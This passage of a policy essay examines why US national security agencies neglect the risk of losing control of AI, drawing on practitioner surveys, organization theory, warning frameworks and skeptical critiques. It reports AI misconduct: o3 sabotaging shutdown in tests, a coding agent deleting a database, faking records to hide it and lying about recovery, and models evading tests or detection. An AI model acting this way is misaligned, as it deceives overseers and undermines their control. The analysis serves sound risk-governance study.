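The 42 people who answered the questions on nuclear weapons were also more worried about accidents than attacks. The risks they chose most often were mistaken AI recommendations and the tendency to trust a machine under time pressure, each chosen by 62 percent. In their written answers, they most feared a nuclear war that nobody intended. These practitioners can easily imagine a danger without an enemy when asked about AI in a system they know well. If their institutions neglect such dangers, the main reason is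 probably not that the specialists fail to imagine them.

Ninety-six percent of respondents said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent said AI should not autonomously control the command and communications systems for those weapons. The first position would require little change, because American policy already keeps launch decisions away from AI. In July 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would write the rule into law. Far fewer respondents, 56 percent, wanted to rule out lethal autonomous action without human authorization, a ban that would restrict the armed forces more than the Pentagon's current directive does.

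### Written answers

The most common complaint in the written answers was that the security community underestimates the pace of AI. "They think they have time to act, react, and plan," one respondent wrote about colleagues. Others described officials who were only starting conversations that specialists had had years before. Respondents' own median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, which the institute calls AGI-like, was 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035.

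Several respondents said there was no framework for acting on warning signs. The RAND researchers had found the same gap by a different method, so the complaint is probably accurate.

Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that reliable warnings would come before an AGI-like system, and 39 percent were skeptical. The institute also asked the 42 people in the cybersecurity section whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, and 48 percent said it depended entirely on how the system was implemented.

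It is unclear how many respondents think their community underrates loss of control. In one summary, the institute writes that most do, but in the detailed findings it attributes warnings about misalignment and eroding oversight to "a smaller but insistent group". Written answers were optional, and the institute gives no count. Its staff used language models to identify recurring themes, then checked the themes by reading the full answers. At least one respondent thought the opposite, that leaders had focused too much on risk and were holding back innovation.

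A minority rejected the whole discussion of AGI and superintelligence. "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote. Others suspected companies of adjusting the definitions to attract investment. Twenty respondents said the step from AGI to superintelligence would never happen. But skepticism about AGI doesn't necessarily mean indifference to risk. An officer who considers today's models unreliable has good reason to keep them away from weapons, whatever happens in 2032. One respondent thought people were vastly overestimating the gains from current AI and vastly underestimating its dangers.

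### Selection and sponsorship

The survey's main weakness is how the institute found its respondents. People who already worry about AI are more likely to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it, and 239 of the 350 people invited did not complete the survey. In the extreme case, if all 239 put the chance of losing control below 10 percent, the share putting it at 10 percent or more would fall from 87 percent of respondents to about 28 percent of everyone invited. The true share is surely somewhere in between. Shanahan and Reiner suggest that the sample's size guards against bias, but a larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem.

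The written answers suggest which way the sample is biased. Respondents describe their colleagues as slower to grasp the technology and less alarmed by it. If they are right, a random sample of officials would express less concern. The survey therefore shows that many insiders who work on AI take loss of control seriously, but not that most officials do.

The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey and was a partner in it, called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Two of the survey's researchers had also written about indications and warning for loss of control in February, in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The institute that published the results has a policy that its funders do not determine its conclusions, and it included findings that a campaigner would not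 have chosen, such as the even split on speed and safety. But the summaries' claims that "most" respondents are above their limit and that they are "very confident" of losing control both exaggerate the alarm, so the detailed findings are more reliable.

All respondents were based in the United States and saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favored the options at the top of each list. The timing also matters, because the survey opened soon after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model and closed just before OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into another company's systems. The July incident therefore cannot explain the level of concern. If the institute repeats the survey, any change in the answers will help test whether security professionals need a precedent before they take a danger seriously.

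### Other groups, in America and abroad

The Institute for Security and Technology says its survey is the first unclassified survey of national security practitioners. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said her organization had found this group very hard to reach. Most of the available comparisons are therefore with foreign policy experts and legislators, and none includes a comparable estimate of the probability of losing control of AI.

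The closest comparison in time is a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published as Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. It reports 362 responses from the council's members and partner institutes, collected between April 30 and June 16, 2026. Only 12 percent of those who named their sector worked for a national government, and 41 percent of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Respondents mentioned loss of control of autonomous systems, but as one of several ways military AI makes war between great powers more likely.

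More than 70 percent of the CFR respondents thought a serious AI accident would lead to more coherent governance, and only 9 percent expected it to make little difference. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal present this as a belief that an accident is the most likely trigger for change, but the question covered only the effect an accident would have if it happened. Still, the answer fits the idea that governments wait for a precedent.

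Strategists from a wider range of countries were more hopeful in late 2025. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, surveyed 447 of them from 72 countries for the Atlantic Council, another American think tank. Fifty-six percent expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs over the next decade, and 32 percent expected a negative one. They were also less sure about AGI, which 58 percent expected by 2036. They may have differed from the institute's respondents partly because of the half year of rapid progress between the surveys and partly because of who was surveyed.

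Some surveys largely exclude hazards that don't involve an adversary. CFR's *Preventive Priorities Survey Launch* describes an annual survey that asks American foreign policy experts to assess 30 ongoing or potential violent conflicts. In the 2026 edition, which had more than 600 participants, the leading concerns included a disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack on American infrastructure, according to CFR. This design is reasonable for a survey about preventing conflict, but an official who used the ranking to set priorities for AI would find an attack listed and no accidents.

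For Congress, the most detailed evidence comes from public statements. *What Washington Says About AGI* describes an exercise in which one AI model collected every member's statements about AI and another scored them. The first model found no substantial quotes from 151 members. The exercise identified roughly 20 members who take AGI seriously, and about a third of these were worried only or mainly about losing a race to China. Politicians can evidently expect very powerful AI without worrying much about controlling it. The scores are noisy, and what members say in public may differ from what they believe.

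Polls of legislative staff and foreign legislators have mostly dealt with other questions. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent of congressional aides want AI rules at both the federal and state levels. In Britain, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44 percent of members of Parliament were optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reports that 6 percent thought existing regulators had the skills to handle it. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* describes another Appraise poll, in which 67 percent were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. The 2023 answers are more than three years old and come from politicians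 who were mostly judging chatbots.

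## Organization theory: agencies built to watch rivals

The practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey could easily imagine an accident without an enemy, especially in nuclear command. But an official with that worry still has to turn it into a report, a budget request or a plan. Organization theory suggests that the worry gets dropped at this step, because agencies act through routines, and security agencies developed most of theirs to deal with opponents.

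The American political scientist Graham Allison made the argument famous with a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. In Allison's "organizational process" model, a government divides problems among departments instead of deciding as one person would, and each department handles its share with procedures it has rehearsed for a few standard scenarios. The model's main prediction is that an organization will do tomorrow roughly what it does today. The US Air Force's Tactical Air Command, for example, designed planes and trained pilots for combat with enemy aircraft, and it changed little when ground troops in Vietnam needed close support.

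Political scientists have criticized the model heavily. Bendor and Hammond's *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) concluded that the model needed substantial reformulation, and Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* found that the revised edition of Allison's book still didn't explain the crisis. The model is safer to use as a guide to where a problem might get stuck than as a law of how governments behave.

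### Where a hazard without an enemy gets stuck

Suppose a planning model on a military network starts leaving bad news out of its reports because reports without bad news scored better in training. Nobody planted this fault, and an agency could overlook it at any of five stages.

- **Mission.** Intelligence agencies exist to watch foreign powers and groups. An American model on an American network is neither, and NSPM-11 likewise directs the agencies' collection on AI toward foreign systems.
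- **Collection.** Officers collect against a target, with satellites, intercepts and human sources. The evidence here would be in computer logs that belong to the military unit or the vendor, where no intelligence officer would normally look.
- **Analysis.** Analysts assess what an opponent can do and what it intends. The American military's definition of a warning indicator, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, refers to "the intention or capability of an adversary". Read literally, the missing bad news indicates nothing.
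- **Budget.** Next year's budget usually starts from this year's, and a rival's arsenal is a good argument for an increase. In the 1960s, according to Allison, the Air Force tried to avoid falling behind any class of enemy aircraft. Misalignment offers no such yardstick.
- **Planning.** A war plan sets out what the enemy may do and how to stop it. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, point out that traditional defense planning covers states and other human groups but not an AI system acting on its own. They work at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and call this a blind spot.

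It may also be no one's job to deal with the fault. Cyber defenders look for intruders, the AI office promotes adoption, testers may have finished their work before the model entered service, and the vendor may never see the reports. Each could reasonably assume that someone else is responsible.

Disputes over which agency should act can delay action even against an obvious enemy. On October 4, 1962, American officials approved a spy flight over western Cuba, but the flight that found the Soviet missiles took place ten days later, partly because the Air Force and the CIA both wanted to fly it. A hazard that no agency wants to handle might go unaddressed for longer.

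Congress could make one agency responsible for the risk of losing control of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, which lists loss of control among the incidents that the Department of Energy may have to evaluate. The department already oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experience with the dangers of its own technology.

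### Slow even against an enemy

Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies American intelligence, examined how the agencies handled al-Qaeda before the September 11, 2001 attacks. They warned of the danger throughout the 1990s, but money kept going into systems that could count Soviet warheads from space. The FBI had declared terrorism its top priority years before the attacks, but in 2001, according to the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, only 6 percent of FBI personnel worked on counterterrorism, and special agents got more time for vacation than for counterterrorism training.

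More than 50 CIA officials had access to information about two suspected terrorists, one with an American visa and the other known to have traveled to the United States, but nobody told the FBI for more than a year. The CIA finally did so 19 days before the September 11 attacks. The FBI gave the search its lowest priority and assigned it to an agent who had just finished his first year. Zegart counts 23 missed opportunities to penetrate and possibly stop the plot. Hindsight makes such opportunities look clearer, but it doesn't change the staffing figures.

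Zegart (2005), in *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies*, attributes the agencies' failure to adapt to the nature of bureaucracies, the self-interest of politicians and officials, and the fragmented structure of the federal government. Dahl notes in *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind* that the 9/11 Commission put more weight on a "failure of imagination". The two diagnoses call for different remedies. Briefings and exercises can help officials imagine a danger, but they don't reassign staff or oblige one agency to warn another. Survey respondents' complaint that nobody has a framework for acting on warning signs seems closer to Zegart's diagnosis.

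The agencies adapted too slowly to al-Qaeda, even though it was an enemy with leaders, intentions and a record of attacks. This counts against the claim that agencies neglect loss of control because it involves no enemy. They may neglect it partly because AI is new. The agencies did change after the September 11 attacks, in the largest restructuring of American intelligence since 1947, which fits the idea that institutions wait for a disaster before they change.

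### How an issue becomes a security matter

In 1998, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory, which describes how issues get onto the security agenda. Under this theory, even a serious danger becomes a security matter only if someone with standing, such as a minister, presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued (the "referent object") and the audience accepts this. Leaders can then take "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind", according to a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*.

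The theory doesn't require an enemy, so loss of control could qualify. But it competes with the claim that America must win an AI race, which has already produced something like emergency measures, such as the Pentagon board that can waive the department's own rules. Treating the rivalry as an emergency can therefore weaken safeguards against a hazard the rivals share. Warnings about loss of control also tend to describe a threat to humanity as a whole, which no security agency is responsible for protecting.

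*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that strategic competition makes audiences more willing to accept security claims, and that people rarely resist claims about abstract threats when they have no direct experience that contradicts them. The second point may work against warnings about loss of control, because officials have never encountered a superintelligent system, but many of them use a chatbot every day and find it useful and fairly harmless.

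Governments that accept AI as a security issue may still understand it differently. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words appear unusually often within 15 words of each other in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability", which are engineering terms, in the American texts, with "health" in the European texts, and with "stability" in the Chinese texts. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so officials discussing "AI safety" with Chinese counterparts may be talking about different problems.

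The texts were mostly about civilian regulation, and word associations show how governments write, which may differ from what they do. Still, the American pattern suggests how governments could come to treat loss of control as a narrower problem of reliability, even though a system can be very reliable at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Loss of control as a warning problem

Agencies handle familiar problems best, so several groups have tried to frame loss of control as a familiar problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use indications and warning, the intelligence method of listing the signs of a danger in advance and watching for them. American agencies developed it during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments.

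To make the method fit, they define its terms without an adversary. An indicator is a behavior that could signal progress toward loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of that behavior, in a laboratory or in real use. They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralization, and gradual drift in a model's behavior. In one documented case of self-preservation, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 experiments by the research group Palisade.

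A scale from 0 to 5 summarizes the situation. At Level 1 the signs appear only in research, and at Level 2 isolated incidents occur in real use. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work.

Analysts know how to use such a list, and an agreed threshold could oblige a superior to respond. The list also works without any theory of what the AI system "wants". But the levels need sharper definitions. The coding agent that deleted a company's database also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and falsely claimed that the data was unrecoverable. As an isolated incident, this belongs at Level 2, but it also involved concealment and measurable harm, which are among the criteria for Level 4. The scale doesn't specify how many criteria a case must meet. Tkeshelashvili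 and colleagues don't say which level applies now or assign specific responses to the levels.

Without an adversary, analysts also lack known preparations to watch for. An army has to move troops and fuel before it invades, so an analyst who sees no movement can be somewhat less concerned. Nobody knows which steps must come before a loss of control, and a model that can recognize tests may show no warning signs during testing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that "unknown unknowns" dominate, that systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond.

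### The model as an insider

Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network would assign the problem to a different office, the one that guards against spies and careless employees. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that an insider is anyone with authorized access who uses it in a way that damages national security. AI models now have such access, including on classified networks. A model that secretly reports information to outsiders would be leaking it, and one that copies itself to another server might be committing theft.

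Insider-threat programs don't depend on an enemy or even on malice, because the government's definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". But most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they don't count an AI model as an insider. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and define in advance which behavior would end its access. The advice is sensible, though Apollo has an interest in it because it tests models for this kind of behavior.

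This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because it assigns the hazard to an existing office with established procedures and a clear response. It also directs attention to the agency's own systems, where the faulty planning model would be.

The comparison with human insiders has limits, even though Pistillo and colleagues call the two risks "functionally indistinguishable". A disloyal employee is usually one person, while a fault in a model is present in every copy. A supervisor can suspend one analyst with little disruption, but would hesitate to suspend a model that a whole command relies on because that might halt the command's work. Background checks and the threat of prison don't apply to software. The insider approach would also miss a slow loss of control in which the model never breaks a rule and people stop checking its recommendations.

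### A rival's careless project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) link the risk of losing control of AI to rivalry between states. They argue that a rival state building a very powerful AI system endangers every other state if it loses control of the system, and may dominate them if it keeps control. Either way, other states have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, first through spying and covert tampering, then through open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, strikes on data centers. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

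Intelligence agencies could start work immediately on the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues. It involves a foreign target to collect on, a government whose intentions analysts can assess, and a plan that military staffs know how to write. This puts loss of control on the security agenda in a form that officials who care only about China can accept.

But Hendrycks and colleagues treat the state's own project mainly as something that rivals might attack. Their argument also gives a state little reason to be careful, because rivals would fear a well-controlled project as much as a reckless one, so better safeguards wouldn't protect it from sabotage. They do propose inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, but these would protect only services such as chatbots, and a careful attempt at superintelligence would still be a target.

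The nuclear comparison has a deeper problem, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out in a mathematical model. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of striking, π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, and D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. With I at 1 and π at one half, a D of 100 means the prize must exceed 102. If D rises to 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,002. The worse the war would be, the stronger the case for waiting.

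In the model's AI race, a state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, because its rival may cause one anyway. A larger catastrophe therefore gives the state no more reason to wait, and the loser of the race cannot punish the winner by retaliating. The model is too pessimistic if one state's restraint slows the other, as it might when each is racing mainly out of fear. Sabotage could also deter a state from racing, since a rival could strike its project before completion. Deterrence would then depend on spies finding the project in time and saboteurs being able to stop it.

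### An opponent that threats may not reach

None of this deters an AI system that is already out of control. Generous and colleagues explain that deterrence needs an opponent that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behavior to avoid punishment. An uncontrolled AI system is unlikely to share that incentive to avoid punishment. If it can copy itself and obtain its own computing power, sanctions, lawsuits and even bombs may stop working.

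A system that resists being shut down behaves as though shutdown matters to it, so threats might influence it. But they might just as easily lead it to hide, and a government would have no reliable way to tell whether a threat had worked.

Generous and colleagues therefore recommend preparation instead of threats. They want an isolated computer for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions, and response teams with resources already in place. They also want tighter secrecy about detection methods, because developers train models on public discussions of how to catch rogue AI, which could teach the models to evade detection.

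People inside a nuclear weapons laboratory wrote this, which is good evidence against a complete blind spot. Even so, they describe rogue AI as a new kind of "threat actor", the nearest category their profession has. Their immediate recommendations for the laboratories are better communication about changing threats, a large computing facility for defense science, and new ways of working with AI. None of them specifically addresses an AI system out of control.

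### Dangers that agencies do manage without an enemy

National security agencies can take a danger seriously even when it doesn't come from an enemy. The Pentagon has long had rules for preventing its own weapons from going off by accident, its directive on autonomous weapons covers malfunctions, and its insider programs cover honest mistakes. Agencies can also fail to take an enemy seriously, as the failures before September 11 show.

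Agencies seem to handle a danger better when it comes from an identifiable object or person and an office has the authority to act on it. A warhead has a custodian and an employee has a supervisor, but a general-purpose model that thousands of people use for different tasks has neither in the same sense. Organizational structure can therefore explain why no office is responsible for the risk of losing control of AI, but it doesn't explain why leaders haven't assigned that risk to one. They can create an office whenever they choose, as Hegseth did to speed up AI adoption.

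Wartime governments have managed even an unprecedented hazard from their own program. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 percent or more, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. But Compton's limit was useful only because physicists could calculate whether the test met it, and nobody can yet do that calculation for a frontier model.

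## Judgment under uncertainty: acting on a risk without precedent

Compton's physicists could calculate their risk, but officials who face an unprecedented danger usually can't. Writers on surprise attacks, natural disasters and rare catastrophes have described how governments in this position overlook real dangers. But governments have also done great harm by acting on dangers that did not exist. Some serious critics think the risk of losing control of AI deserves little attention.

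### Why unfamiliar dangers look unlikely

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" in his foreword to Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a history of the warnings before Japan's attack in December 1941. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints the passage. A possibility that planners have never considered looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no reason to consider it. This reasoning is circular, because their only evidence that the event is unlikely is that they have not thought about it. Before Pearl Harbor, American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments, but it expected a different kind of trouble.

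Schelling blamed officials' competing duties, not stupidity. The officials who plan also negotiate with allies and defend budgets, and that work seems to require them to focus on a few vivid, simple dangers. He called the result a "poverty of expectations". Pearl Harbor had a precedent, since Japan had opened its 1904 war against Russia with a surprise attack on the fleet at Port Arthur, but a precedent evidently helps only if the people in charge have it in mind.

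Clarke and Eddy, two former White House security officials, studied experts whose correct warnings nobody heeded. They use the term "initial occurrence syndrome" for the habit of rejecting a prediction because nothing like it has happened before. In one case, which Richard Clarke described to Big Think, the American ambassador in Damascus, Robert Ford, predicted that terrorists would seize a large territory with cities of more than a million people. No terrorist group had ever done that, and officials in Washington thought Ford was exaggerating. British, German, Israeli and Jordanian experts did not see the danger either until the Islamic State (ISIS) held the cities.

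According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke considers a warning worth heeding when a recognized expert offers data and invites colleagues to prove it wrong. This test suits a case like the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had warned about a particular seal. It is harder to apply to loss of control, because the dispute is mostly about whether laboratory results carry over to real deployments. Clarke and Eddy asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence will probably doom humanity, was such an expert, but left the question open.

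They also picked historical cases in which the warnings came true, so the cases can't show how many similar warnings were wrong. A reviewer of their book on the blog Bayesian Investor (2018) thought they were better than most people at choosing which warnings to investigate, but was not convinced that they had explained how they did it.

In a tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, people can watch the fish disappear and learn to agree on limits. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that rare catastrophes don't allow this kind of learning. People have no example to recall (the "unavailability heuristic"), and their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims ("mass numbing"). The threat of punishment is also weak ("underdeterrence"), since a large enough disaster could leave nobody able to pay damages or collect them.

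Wiener argues that this inability to learn from experience is a better reason for early precaution than uncertainty itself. The argument is strong for strict loss of control, which would be permanent, but weaker for bounded loss of control, because governments could investigate afterward and tighten the rules, though only after serious harm. Wiener also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely. Hegseth could argue that delaying military AI while China continues would have this effect.

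Research on the psychology of risk supports both sides. People buy too little insurance against unlikely disasters, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), but *Assessing Risk in the Absence of Quantifiability* (Keller, 2016) describes a large literature in which people overestimate rare risks that are "evocative". Robot uprisings fit that description, unlike a planning model that leaves out bad news. Each camp in the AI debate also tries to explain why the other is mistaken, but these explanations don't show who is right about the danger. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorted speakers' arguments about AI risk, found six who blamed complacency or denial for delays in safety work and two who blamed fiction and culture for fear of AI.

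Minor accidents may not stop officials from neglecting the risk. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, argues that people who have lived through small hazards treat them as an upper limit on what can happen. If so, the AI incidents of 2026, which were contained, could reassure officials as easily as alarm them.

### One warning sign, two offices

Even officials free of these biases could disagree about the same evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why. Call an AI system dangerous if it will cause a serious loss of control unless somebody intervenes. Suppose that a certain warning sign, such as an attempt to get around a restriction, appears in half of dangerous systems and a tenth of safe ones. If an office starts by giving the system a probability *p* of being dangerous, then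 after seeing the sign it should believe

P(dangerous | sign) = 0.5*p* / (0.5*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

A skeptical office regards the system as ordinary software and starts at 1 percent, which gives 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.099), or about 5 percent. A worried office starts at 33 percent, practitioners' median answer to a broader question about losing control, which gives 0.165 / (0.165 + 0.067), or about 71 percent.

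Both offices reasoned correctly. The sign is five times as common in dangerous systems as in safe ones, so each office multiplied its odds by five. But the skeptical office still thinks a false alarm is about twenty times as likely as a real one, while the worried office thinks it has probably found a dangerous system. Each may conclude that the other is incompetent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that contradictory worldviews can each seem "tautological" to the people who hold them.

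More evidence should bring the offices closer to agreement. After three independent signs of this kind, the skeptical office would reach 56 percent and the worried one 98 percent. But signs from AI tests are often not independent, because one quirk of training can show up in many tests.

The offices may also disagree about how informative the sign is. If contrived tests provoke it in 40 percent of safe systems, seeing it raises the skeptical office's estimate only from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. A dangerous model that recognizes tests may hide the sign, which would make it less common in dangerous systems and so less informative when it appears. Even with the original figures, a clean result would lower the worried office's estimate only from 33 percent to about 21 percent.

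### What each office would pay for

Under a simple decision rule, these beliefs justify a measure when the probability of the loss, multiplied by the amount of the loss the measure would prevent, exceeds the measure's cost. The break-even probability is therefore the cost divided by the preventable loss.

Suppose the loss would be $1.4 billion, the threshold for a national-level event. The prices and effects below are invented.

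| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented | Break-even probability | Skeptical office | Worried office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and rehearse a response plan | $1 million | $140 million | 0.7 percent | Acts even without the sign | Acts even without the sign |
| Monitor the system independently | $20 million | $700 million | 2.9 percent | Acts only after the sign | Acts even without the sign |
| Keep the system out of service for a year | $600 million | $1.4 billion | 43 percent | Does not act | Acts only after the sign |

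The offices all agree about the cheap measure and disagree most about the expensive one. So they may not need to argue over whether the true figure is 5 or 71 percent, depending on which measure is proposed.

In practice, nobody has numbers this good. If the probability could be anything from 0.1 to 30 percent, the monitoring would cost $20 million and save between $700,000 and $210 million on average. An official who wants to refuse can cite the low figure and an advocate the high one, and neither can prove the other wrong. Refusing is also easier to defend, because the $20 million appears in this year's budget, while the possible loss doesn't appear in any budget. Hegseth's judgment that slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment has the same problem, because he compares two expected losses without giving a number for either.

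Precise figures can mislead too. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past technological disasters, organizations often multiply together the small failure probabilities of individual components, then ignore the risk because the result is tiny. If four safeguards each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, all four will fail at once only once in 100 million times. But if all four rely on the same AI model, one flaw could defeat them all, and the true figure might be close to one in 100.

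*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write catastrophe scenarios and a separate group, acting like insurance underwriters, estimate each scenario's probability and cost. This should keep estimates from rising just because a scenario is frightening. But the paper's argument that underwriters would calm exaggerated fears assumes that they make smaller errors about larger calamities. That assumption is doubtful for loss of control, where the largest events have the least data.

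### The case for giving the risk little weight

The best-known skeptical account is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. New AI methods may appear quickly, but companies must then build products from them, and people and organizations must learn to use those products. They expect this to take decades in the uses that matter most. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in the meantime. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

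They accept that AI causes accidents and that misalignment needs attention, but they oppose drastic policy designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence. They think such policy would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, and they would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They describe the downsides of extraordinary measures in more detail in a 2026 essay, announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). If they are right, an agency that adopts AI steadily and keeps each system within limits is weighing the risk about correctly.

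The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects for a different reason. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of speculative "existential" risk has displaced safety standards that already worked. Engineers of nuclear plants and weapons start from a risk threshold, a stated level of danger that society will accept, and then show that a particular system in a particular use stays below it. At the strictest of the four levels the paper cites, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is called on.

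AI laboratories promise that a model won't "autonomously attempt to strategically undermine" their safety measures, but they don't specify a failure rate or the setting in which the promise applies. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this unfavorably with aviation, where regulators certify a specific design under specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on general puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can identify targets. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse laboratories and AI safety organizations of using existential risk and the supposed race with China to justify faster military adoption under weaker standards.

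Khlaaf and Myers West want the armed forces to apply their old standards to AI, and they believe many current systems would fail. An official could not honestly cite their argument as a reason to move faster.

The skeptics' most painful evidence is the record of exaggerated threats. In October 2002, President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof of Iraq's weapons programs, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud. American intelligence agencies judged that month that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States invaded in March 2003, and inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary at the time, cites Schelling's foreword in the *Author's Note* to his memoir,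 so a leader can evidently appreciate its warning against a poverty of expectations and still make the opposite error of overestimating a threat.

False alarms also make people pay less attention to warnings. Schelling listed "the alarm that has gone off so often it has been disconnected" among the causes of surprise. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts about one wave of public alarm over AI safety every year since 2023. Writing in September, after the year's most serious incidents, Sinha still thought the fear of "rogue synthetic minds" misdirects public concern and derails policy.

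### Replies, and what has changed since 2025

The harm in Iraq came from an invasion that nobody could undo once the intelligence proved wrong. That is a strong argument against bombing a rival's data centers on uncertain intelligence. Testing a model or rehearsing a shutdown may waste money, but it can't do harm on that scale. The intelligence on Iraq also concerned a threat from a hostile state, so the lesson applies at least as much to alarming estimates of China's progress in AI as to warnings about losing control of AI.

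AI Now is right that a numerical threshold for a defined use is better than a vague promise. But conventional tests can miss a wrong goal that a model learned in training, so the old standards need additions. Even without them, the old standards would keep many unproven systems away from weapons and command networks, where a loss of control would do the most damage. A defense ministry could therefore reduce the risk by following AI Now's advice, even if it rejects the idea of rogue AI.

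Narayanan and Kapoor say that *AI as Normal Technology* describes the median outcome and that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. The case for precaution concerns outcomes much worse than the median, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The skeptical office in the example could accept nearly all of the essay and still pay for monitoring after a warning sign. CNAS (2025) argues that nobody knows whether artificial general intelligence is possible or controllable, but that policymakers should still take precautions against the worst outcomes.

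AI has advanced very quickly since the essay appeared. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that skeptics could once reasonably assume AI was unable to do a task until someone proved otherwise, but that they now bear the burden of proof. That is fair for capabilities, since it is much harder than it was in early 2025 to name intellectual work that AI will certainly not do soon. Whether people can control such systems is a separate question, because a more capable model may be better both at following instructions and at evading them.

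Adoption has been fast as well. The number of daily users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil has surged, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of slow diffusion. But Narayanan and Kapoor treat highly consequential tasks separately, and drafting a memo with a chatbot is less consequential than letting an agent run part of a campaign. The Pentagon's Agent Network project is a better test of their forecast. If armed forces hand highly consequential tasks to agents within a few years, the forecast will have been wrong about the tasks that matter most for security.

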